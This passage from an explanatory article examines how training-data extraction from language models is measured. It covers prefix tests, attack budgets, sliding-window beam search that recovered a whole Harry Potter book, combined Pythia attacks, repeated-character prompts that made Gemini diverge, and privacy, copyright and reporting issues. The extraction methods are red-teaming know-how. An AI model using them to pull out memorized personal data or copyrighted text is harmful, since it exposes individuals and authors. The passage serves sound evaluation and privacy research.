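The 36% also does not apply to the training data as a whole. Nasr and colleagues say only that the sequences came from a dataset released with the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues. The test succeeded on 30% of them, close to the 33% that that study reported for 50-token prefixes on its balanced sample. A random sample of the Pile would have given a much lower rate, so the sequences almost certainly include far more duplicated text than the Pile as a whole.

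Both methods worked better on sequences with more duplicates, so the attack would probably recover a smaller share of ordinary training text. The table doesn't show whether it would still recover 36% of the passages the test finds, because that depends on how quickly each method gets worse as duplicates become rarer.

Testing all 16,647 sequences with their true prefixes takes less than a million generated tokens, at 50 per sequence, while the attack used several hundred billion. The attack was not aimed at these sequences and recovered a great deal of other text, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but it shows how much a true prefix helps someone who wants a particular passage.

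### Recognizing training text without the training data

In these experiments, the researchers checked the attack's output against the training data. An attacker can't do this, and neither can a researcher studying a model whose training data is undisclosed.

For such models, Nasr and colleagues combined four public datasets into a nine-terabyte collection of web text, code, papers and other documents. They treated a long, varied string as training text if it occurred anywhere in the collection. They found 165,628 different copied strings in a billion tokens of GPT-2's output.

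This method misses any training text that isn't in the collection, so its results are hard to compare between models. For example, 0.515% of the tokens Mistral 7B generated were inside a copied stretch, compared with 0.069% for Falcon 7B. Mistral may have memorized more, or its training data may overlap more with the collection. Nasr and colleagues thought the difference was probably too large for the overlap to explain completely.

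The researchers also compared automatic and manual searches on 494 outputs from a commercial model. The automatic search found training text in 70 of them. When the researchers searched Google by hand and also accepted near-exact matches, they found it in 150. The automatic search therefore missed more than half of what a careful person could find, although the manual search took much longer.

Neither method can confirm text that was never public. An attacker can often check a phone number elsewhere, but usually has no way to confirm the wording of a private e-mail. For that, the attacker has to rely on scores like those from the GPT-2 attack, where even the best combination of prompts and score was wrong for a third of the samples.

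A low rate of copying in ordinary use does not prove that a production chat model has memorized little of its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) concludes that extraction remains a risk despite safeguards.

### Knowing the prefix but having limited attempts

In the comparison on GPT-Neo 6B, the attacker lacked the true prefixes but made far more attempts, so the result reflects both differences. Measuring the effect of the number of attempts alone requires keeping the prompts the same.

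In the July 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, every prompt to Llama 3.1 70B was a 50-token prefix taken verbatim from *The Da Vinci Code*. The table shows how much of the book they counted as memorized and how much someone with these prefixes could obtain. The near-verbatim figures allow up to five token edits.

| What counts | Exact | Near-verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable output from beam search | 6.1% | 13.6% |
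| Any of the 800 outputs from beam search | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| A 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 samples | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Memorized, according to a comparison with a later book | 68.5% | 51.5% |

The difference between 12.3% and 68.5% consists of text that the model produces too rarely. It is not due to a lack of knowledge, since the prompts were the same. By the formula for repeated attempts, a suffix must appear about once in 33,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000.

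The near-verbatim figure in the last row is lower than the exact figure, even though every exact copy also counts as near-verbatim. This happens because beam search misses many improbable texts that the exact calculation includes.

Beam search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, yet it recovered passages, covering 1.8% of the book, that sampling would probably not produce within 100,000 attempts. An attacker can therefore sometimes recover more text with fewer attempts by choosing a better decoding method.

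Someone who has the book can pick the right text from 800 outputs. Without the book, they might just take the most probable output, which reduces the share of exact copies in the table from 10.4% to 6.1%.

Whether 100,000 attempts is realistic depends on the service. According to More and colleagues, OpenAI let customers on its $5 plan send 3,500 queries per minute to GPT-3.5 in September 2024. At that rate, 100,000 attempts at one passage would take about half an hour. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 1,000 separate passages of 100 tokens, so making 100,000 attempts at each would take almost three weeks.

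Even then, the attacker would need half the book to supply the prefixes. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues say that nobody would realistically extract a whole book this way. The attacker might also have to generate a suffix a thousand times and would not know which version was correct. The 12.3% is therefore still a generous estimate of what someone without the book could recover.

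A smaller experiment in the GPT-2 study shows how some extra knowledge can help when many attempts are not enough. Carlini and colleagues examined links to Reddit posts that were repeated within a single training document. They prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the opening shared by all the links and sampled 10,000 continuations from each model. The largest model produced every link they examined that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest produced none.

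The researchers then added the random six-character code that identifies each post to the prompt and used a decoding method similar to beam search. The medium-sized model produced four more links, and the smallest model produced the link that occurred 359 times. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the code alone.

### A whole book from its first few words

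An attacker sometimes needs very little knowledge of the text and only one attempt. Cooper and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, starting from six tokens of the first chapter's opening line.

The researchers used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time and added them to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, they removed the oldest 50 at every step. From then on, the prompt consisted entirely of the model's own output.

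This worked because the model had memorized the book so thoroughly that, with long prefixes, many of the suffix probabilities were close to 100%.

The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers replaced the end-of-text token with the heading of the next chapter, such as "CHAPTER THREE". They also tried a handful of settings and openings before they got this result.

The generated text had a similarity score of 0.992 with the original, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and other formatting. The model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph but then continued with the correct text.

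The researchers needed the real book only to measure how accurate the copy was. Anyone who knows how the novel begins could have started the extraction. Any reader would recognize the result as a Harry Potter story, but a reader without the book could not tell where a line was missing.

Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the same model's most probable output exactly matched only a small part of the book, even with true prefixes. A program that used its own output as prefixes would probably soon diverge from the original text.

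In the 2020 attack, Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with a piece of source code it had produced and extended the code to a complete file of 1,450 lines. An attacker who finds one fragment of a heavily memorized document may therefore be able to recover much more of it.

### Combining several prompts and models

In experiments on Pythia models, More and colleagues varied the prompt, the model size and the stage of training. They argue that real attackers can combine these variations, which makes them stronger than the standard test assumes.

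Combining any two of these kinds of variation extracted two to three times as much as the starting setup, although the paper's summary gives only a factor of two. Most of the extracted sequences came from all five model sizes, but each size also produced some that no other did. Leaving out the largest model changed the combined result little.

This matters for an attacker with a limited budget, because large models and long prompts cost more to run. More and colleagues assumed that the cost doubles when the model is twice as large and quadruples when the prompt is twice as long. Under this assumption, the best combination of cheaper setups extracted more than the most expensive setup the same budget could buy. But they found the best combination by comparing the extraction rates of all possible ones. An outsider wouldn't know these rates and might choose a worse combination.

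Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the extraction rate, but combining attacks still recovered considerably more than a single attack did.

They also tested the method on 2,000 pieces of personal information from the Pile. They prompted the models with the text that preceded each piece and counted a success if the correct information appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens. The best single setup recovered 22.2% of the pieces. Combining model sizes raised this to 31.0%, and combining copies from different stages of training raised it to 33.1%.

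These experiments are more realistic than the standard test because they allow several attempts, but they still assume that the attacker has text from the training data. The Pythia models also all trained on the same data in the same order, whereas successive versions of a commercial model may train on different data. More and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over fully.

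The study also does not address how an attacker would recognize the correct output, because it counts a success if any one of the outputs is correct. If an attacker sent the same prompt to five models and got five different phone numbers, one of which was real, the study would count this as a successful extraction, but the attacker would still have to find out which number was real.

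## When the measurement is informative

People use extraction rates to compare released models, choose training methods, look for privacy leaks and argue copyright cases. A result that is good evidence for one purpose can be nearly useless for another, so testers should decide what they want to learn before they choose the settings.

### Comparing released models

Google has published a series of results with similar settings. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company sampled more than 700,000 training documents and used a prefix and suffix of 50 tokens each. An output counted as exactly memorized if every token matched, and approximately memorized if it was within an edit distance of 10%. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models, uses the same lengths and matching rules. Both families had lower rates than earlier Google models, but the reports show the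 total rates only in charts.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one billion weights using differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model. They tested it with the Gemma 3 method and detected no memorization.

Other developers use different measures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) samples sequences that occur at different frequencies in Meta's training data and counts a success if the model's output includes the true continuation. It weights the averages by how common each kind of text is. *Apertus* (2025) prompts a family of open models with books that their developers repeated up to 128 times in training, and uses ROUGE-L to score the output's overlap with the original text.

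| Model | Text tested | Prefix and suffix | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Over 700,000 training documents | 50 tokens each | Exact, or within 10% | Lower than earlier Google models |
| Gemma 3 | Sample spread across training corpora | 50 tokens each | Exact, or within 10% | Lower than earlier Google models |
| VaultGemma | About 1 million training samples | 50 tokens each | Exact, or within 10% | None detected |
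| Llama 3 405B | Sequences of varying frequency | Several lengths | Output includes the true continuation | 1.13% (n = 50), 3.91% (n = 1,000) |
| Apertus | Books repeated up to 128 times | Prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens | ROUGE-L overlap | No higher than the baseline |

The Google results are roughly comparable with each other, but Google tests each model on its own training data, so a lower rate may come from a change in the data. The sampling may also have changed. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a uniform sample of the entire dataset, while the Gemma 3 report describes a sample spread uniformly across different corpora. If this means equal numbers of samples from each corpus, small corpora influence the average more than their size justifies.

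Meta applied the same method to Llama 3 and Llama 2, each with its own training data, and found roughly the same memorization rate at equivalent size. This comparison is more useful than one between Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which were measured with different sampling, weighting and matching rules. Because of those differences, the 1.13% for Llama 3 does not show that it memorized more than Gemma 3.

Even within Google's series, the matching rule affects how large the improvement looks. Approximate memorization was about 1.5 times as common as exact memorization in the first Gemma models and about 24 times as common in Gemma 3. If the exact rate fell from 1% to 0.01% between two models with these ratios, the approximate rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.24%. That is about a sixfold improvement, compared with a hundredfold one under exact matching.

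A result of zero also needs a sample size. If the true rate is r, a random sample of N passages contains no matches with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about

r ≈ 3 / N.

For a million passages, the limit is 0.0003%. That is very low, but a training set of a trillion tokens contains ten billion 100-token passages, and 0.0003% of those is 30,000.

Newer reports do not always include a memorization rate. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions only that Google filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation. Without a measurement, readers can't tell how well the filter worked.

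### Comparing training choices

Prompting with training data is especially useful when a developer changes one part of training and wants to know whether that raised or lowered memorization. The developer can test the models trained with and without the change using the same prefixes, decoding method and matching rule. The absolute rates still depend on those settings, but the settings can't explain a difference between the models.

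Using the same passages also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an old model completes 130 of 10,000 passages and a new one completes 90. If 60 passages are in both groups, the old model alone completes 70 and the new model alone completes 30. With b and c for these last two numbers and n for the number of passages, the difference in rates and its standard error are

(b − c)/n and √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

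The difference is 0.40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.20 to 0.60. Two separate samples with the same rates would give a wider interval of about 0.11 to 0.69.

When a developer compares models trained before and after removing duplicates, the choice of test passages can distort the result. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 passages includes 100 copies of one software license, and a model can complete only the license. A uniform sample gives a rate of about 10%. If the developer removes 99 of the copies and samples from the cleaned corpus, the same model scores about 0.1%. The developer should therefore draw the passages once, from the original corpus, and test both models on them. Carlini and colleagues did this in effect when they grouped passages by how often they occurred before deduplication.

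A study by Barmina and colleagues illustrates why the prompts should stay fixed. They compared Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, with DFM Decoder, the same model after further training on a mixture of Danish text and some of the original English data. With the same prefixes from the English corpus, the share of outputs containing a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens fell from 13.6% for Comma to 11.4% for DFM Decoder. Without a prompt, only 1.9% of DFM Decoder's outputs contained such a stretch from the English corpus, largely because the model now wrote mostly in Danish. About 11% of the same outputs contained a long stretch from the Danish corpus.

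The matching rule also has to suit the change. Goldfish loss is a training method that skips some tokens, so the model is not directly trained to predict them. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that this method reduced exact matches to about the level for text the models had not seen in the experiment, even for a model with 405 billion weights. But a model that copies everything except the skipped tokens would also produce no exact match, so the result alone does not rule out near copies.

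Xu and colleagues tested the method with ROUGE-L, a metric on which near copies also score highly. They trained models of the same sizes with and without Goldfish loss, gave them 50-token prefixes and scored the next 500 tokens. After 128 repetitions, the ordinary 8-billion-weight model scored above 0.95 on most sequences, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. This is stronger evidence that the method reduces copying, because a few wrong tokens would lower the score only slightly. The Goldfish models also performed about as well as the ordinary ones on other tasks.

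A fixed comparison still needs controls, because a training method can improve prediction as well as memorization. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) compares a model designed as a long-term memory with an ordinary model trained on the same biology data with the same budget. On 1,024 training prompts, the memory model reproduced the next 16 tokens 49.7% of the time under greedy decoding, and the ordinary model did so 42.4% of the time. The difference is too large to be sampling error, but the prompts also included a task description, and the answers followed a regular format. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning the task better. Testing both models on unseen examples of the same task would show how much.

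Developers should also check the result with more than one decoding method, since greedy decoding and sampling can rank two models differently. In this study, the researchers wanted higher extraction because the model was meant to retain its training data reliably.

### Checking for privacy leaks

A corpus average is very weak evidence of whether a model will output one person's record. If the training data contained a billion documents, a random sample of 700,000 would have a 0.07% chance of including a particular e-mail. Even if the sample included it and the model output it, the average rate would barely change.

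Google also runs the memorized outputs through an automated tool that looks for personal information and produces many false alarms. The tool flagged nothing for Gemma 3 or the Gemini 2 models. This result is less reassuring if the tool checked few outputs. If 0.01% of 700,000 documents led to memorized outputs, for example, the tool would have checked only 70. Finding nothing in 70 outputs is compatible with up to about 4% of memorized outputs containing personal information.

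The Gemma 2 report shows why the denominator matters. It gives the share of memorized data with lower-severity personal information as 0.00026%. For even one memorized output to contain such information at that rate, there would have to be at least 385,000 memorized outputs. The figure is more likely a share of everything Google tested, in which case personal information could be much more common among the memorized outputs.

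A tester worried about phone numbers should draw a separate sample of records that contain them, with only the number as the suffix. The resulting rate applies to those records, not to the whole corpus. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that their Enron results may not represent the rest of the Pile.

The number of attempts should reflect how many an attacker could realistically make. A phone number that the model outputs with a probability of one in 10,000 would fall below the 0.1% threshold that researchers have used for books, but someone who sent the prompt 30,000 times would have about a 95% chance of seeing it.

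Short items also need a different control, because a model can guess many of them. Tiwari and colleagues divide the probability of a suffix after its prefix by its probability without one:

Pr(s | p) / Pr(s).

In the examples with four-token names, places and political figures had low scores. The high-scoring sequences returned very few web search results, which suggests that the prefix had led the model to something specific. For phone numbers, a tester can replace the true number with 999 random numbers in the same format and check where the true one ranks. If it ranks first, the model has probably learned it, though area codes and other patterns can make some numbers more likely.

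Even a careful test of this kind covers only the records and prompts that the tester tried. Melis and colleagues treat extraction rates as a measure of average privacy risk, and use a different method to study the worst case. Differential privacy gives a real worst-case guarantee. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two training sets that differ in one example, and S any set of outcomes. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

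Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy, with ε = 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one example to the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. Suppose a random seven-digit number occurs in only one example. A model that never saw it would guess it once in ten million attempts, and VaultGemma would produce it with a probability of at most about 7.4 in ten million. The limit is weaker if the number occurs in several examples. Models trained with differential privacy also still perform worse than ordinary ones.

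An extraction test can reveal a leak, but it can't rule one out. If the model produces a private record from its true prefix, the developer knows that someone with that prefix can recover the record. If the model doesn't produce it, an attacker may still succeed with another prompt.

### Copyright disputes

Copyright cases usually concern particular works, so the most useful measurement is a sliding-window test of the work itself. The test should count near matches, because a copy does not have to be exact to infringe. Copying part of a work can also infringe, so even low coverage can matter if the extracted text is original to the author. The tester should therefore leave out copyright notices and quotations from other books.

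The legal significance of such a test depends on whether the model itself counts as a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. US copyright law defines a copy as a physical object that holds a work in a stable form, from which people can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. They reason that if someone can recover a near-exact version of the text from the weights, the weights hold that text, even though nobody can point to where it is. On this view, the company makes a copy when it trains the model, even if no user ever extracts the text.

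Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to be more practical and ask how easily someone can extract the work. (Cooper co-wrote both papers, and Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases.) They consider the first Harry Potter book an easy case. Llama 3.1 70B produces nearly all of it from a short opening, with the same result on every run, so a court would probably find a copy in the model.

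Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which Meta used to train its Llama models, is at the other extreme. When Lemley and Cooper tried the same method with the novel's opening sentences, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a different story. They think the model contains no copy of the book in any meaningful legal sense, although a better extraction method might change that conclusion.

The hardest cases are works that a model generates only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model probably does not contain a copy, in the legal sense, of such a work. They argue that the model stores ingredients that can produce the text, and that the copy comes into existence only when the model generates it. Otherwise, the model would also have to store every other text it could generate.

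They acknowledge a good objection to this argument. A memorized passage might have a probability of one in a thousand, while every other output has a probability of one in 100 million. The memorized passage is then 100,000 times as likely as any alternative, which suggests the model stores that passage in a way it does not store the alternatives.

The number of random attempts needed to produce a passage is an unreliable measure of how easy it is to extract. If no other continuation is as likely, beam search may return the passage on every run, even if random sampling produces it only once in a thousand attempts. A tester who wants to help a court should therefore report the result of a deterministic search as well as the suffix probability. The tester should also use separate thresholds for memorization and ease of extraction, because a model can memorize a passage that nobody could realistically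 extract by sampling.

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs, and the case is under appeal. The same month, an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the Getty Images photographs used to train it. The cases involved different laws, kinds of model and evidence. Lemley and Cooper write that US courts have not yet decided the question.

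Even if US courts find that models contain copies, the developers could still win. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat a copy as too trivial to matter if users can't practically extract it, or might find the copying to be fair use. For both arguments, the finished product's safeguards and its users' behavior matter as well as the model's weights.

These measurements gave very different results in the lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the figures in the parties' September 2026 filings for summary judgment. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts reported similar or lower rates. When they deliberately tried to extract articles, using more than 250 million prompts, they obtained parts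 of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

The conversation logs show how often users received copied articles, which is relevant to how much ChatGPT harms the publishers' business. The deliberate prompts are better evidence of what the models had memorized, but they do not show how often a reader would use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. Even at a rate of 0.00012%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would reproduce protected text about 120 times a day.

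### What users of a chat product will see

Extraction rates can't predict how often ordinary users will encounter copied text. For each prompt x, let Pr(x) be the probability that a user sends it and Pr(copy | x) the probability that the product then shows copied training text. The overall rate is

Σ Pr(x) × Pr(copy | x),

where the sum includes every possible prompt. The standard test provides no information about Pr(x), because the tester chooses the prompts. It also measures the second probability only for true prefixes, usually on a base model instead of the finished product.

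The extraction rate of a base model can be too high or too low as an estimate for a product built on it. Satvaty and colleagues found that a chat template lowers the measured rate, and a filter may block copied text after the model generates it. But a product with web search can show an article word for word even if the model never memorized it, because the software puts the article in the prompt.

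Prompting a model with its training data doesn't give a reliable upper limit on how often it will copy that data when the prompt contains no training text. Barmina and colleagues found that base models produced a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs after everyday sentences and in 9.0% to 13.6% after true prefixes. But OLMo 3 32B did so in 41.4% of outputs when it had no prompt.

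They summarize such comparisons with a propensity score. If f_p is the amount of copying with ordinary prompts and f_c the amount with training prefixes, the score is

f_p / (f_p + f_c).

A score of 0.5 means both kinds of prompt produce the same amount of copying. For near-verbatim copying, ordinary sentences scored between 0.017 and 0.201. These scores do not apply directly to chat products because the researchers tested only base models and did not use real user prompts. They note that training a model as an assistant could raise or lower the score.

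A tester also cannot estimate practical risk by multiplying an extraction rate by a fixed factor. The attack on GPT-Neo recovered 36% of the sequences that the test found, but that figure depends on the model, the sample and the length of the attack.

Developers can measure some practical extraction directly by attacking the finished model. Google tried to make its Gemini 2.5 models abandon their usual behavior by filling the prompt with one repeated character. This worked in about 59% of attempts, and about 0.2% of the resulting outputs matched training data, often standard code or web text. But to find out what ordinary users see, a developer needs a random sample of real conversations and a way to search them for training text.

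### What to report

Readers can interpret an extraction rate only if they know how the tester obtained it. The table lists the details to report, with Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B as an example.

| Detail | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Size, release, and whether it is a base model or a chat model | OLMo 2 32B, base model |
| Data sampled | Source, number of passages and method of selection | 5,000 passages drawn uniformly from Wikipedia entries in the training data |
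| Prefix and suffix length | Both lengths in tokens, and the exact prompt if it contains anything else | 50 tokens each, with no added instructions |
| Decoding | Method and all settings, such as k and temperature | Greedy decoding |
| Attempts | Number per passage, and the required chance of success if the tester samples | One |
| Matching rule | Exact, or the number and kind of edits allowed | All 50 tokens exact |
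| Controls | Source of the unseen text, and how often the model completes it | 5,000 passages from later entries, of which the model completed one |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval and how the tester calculated it | 0.74%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.5% to 1.0% |
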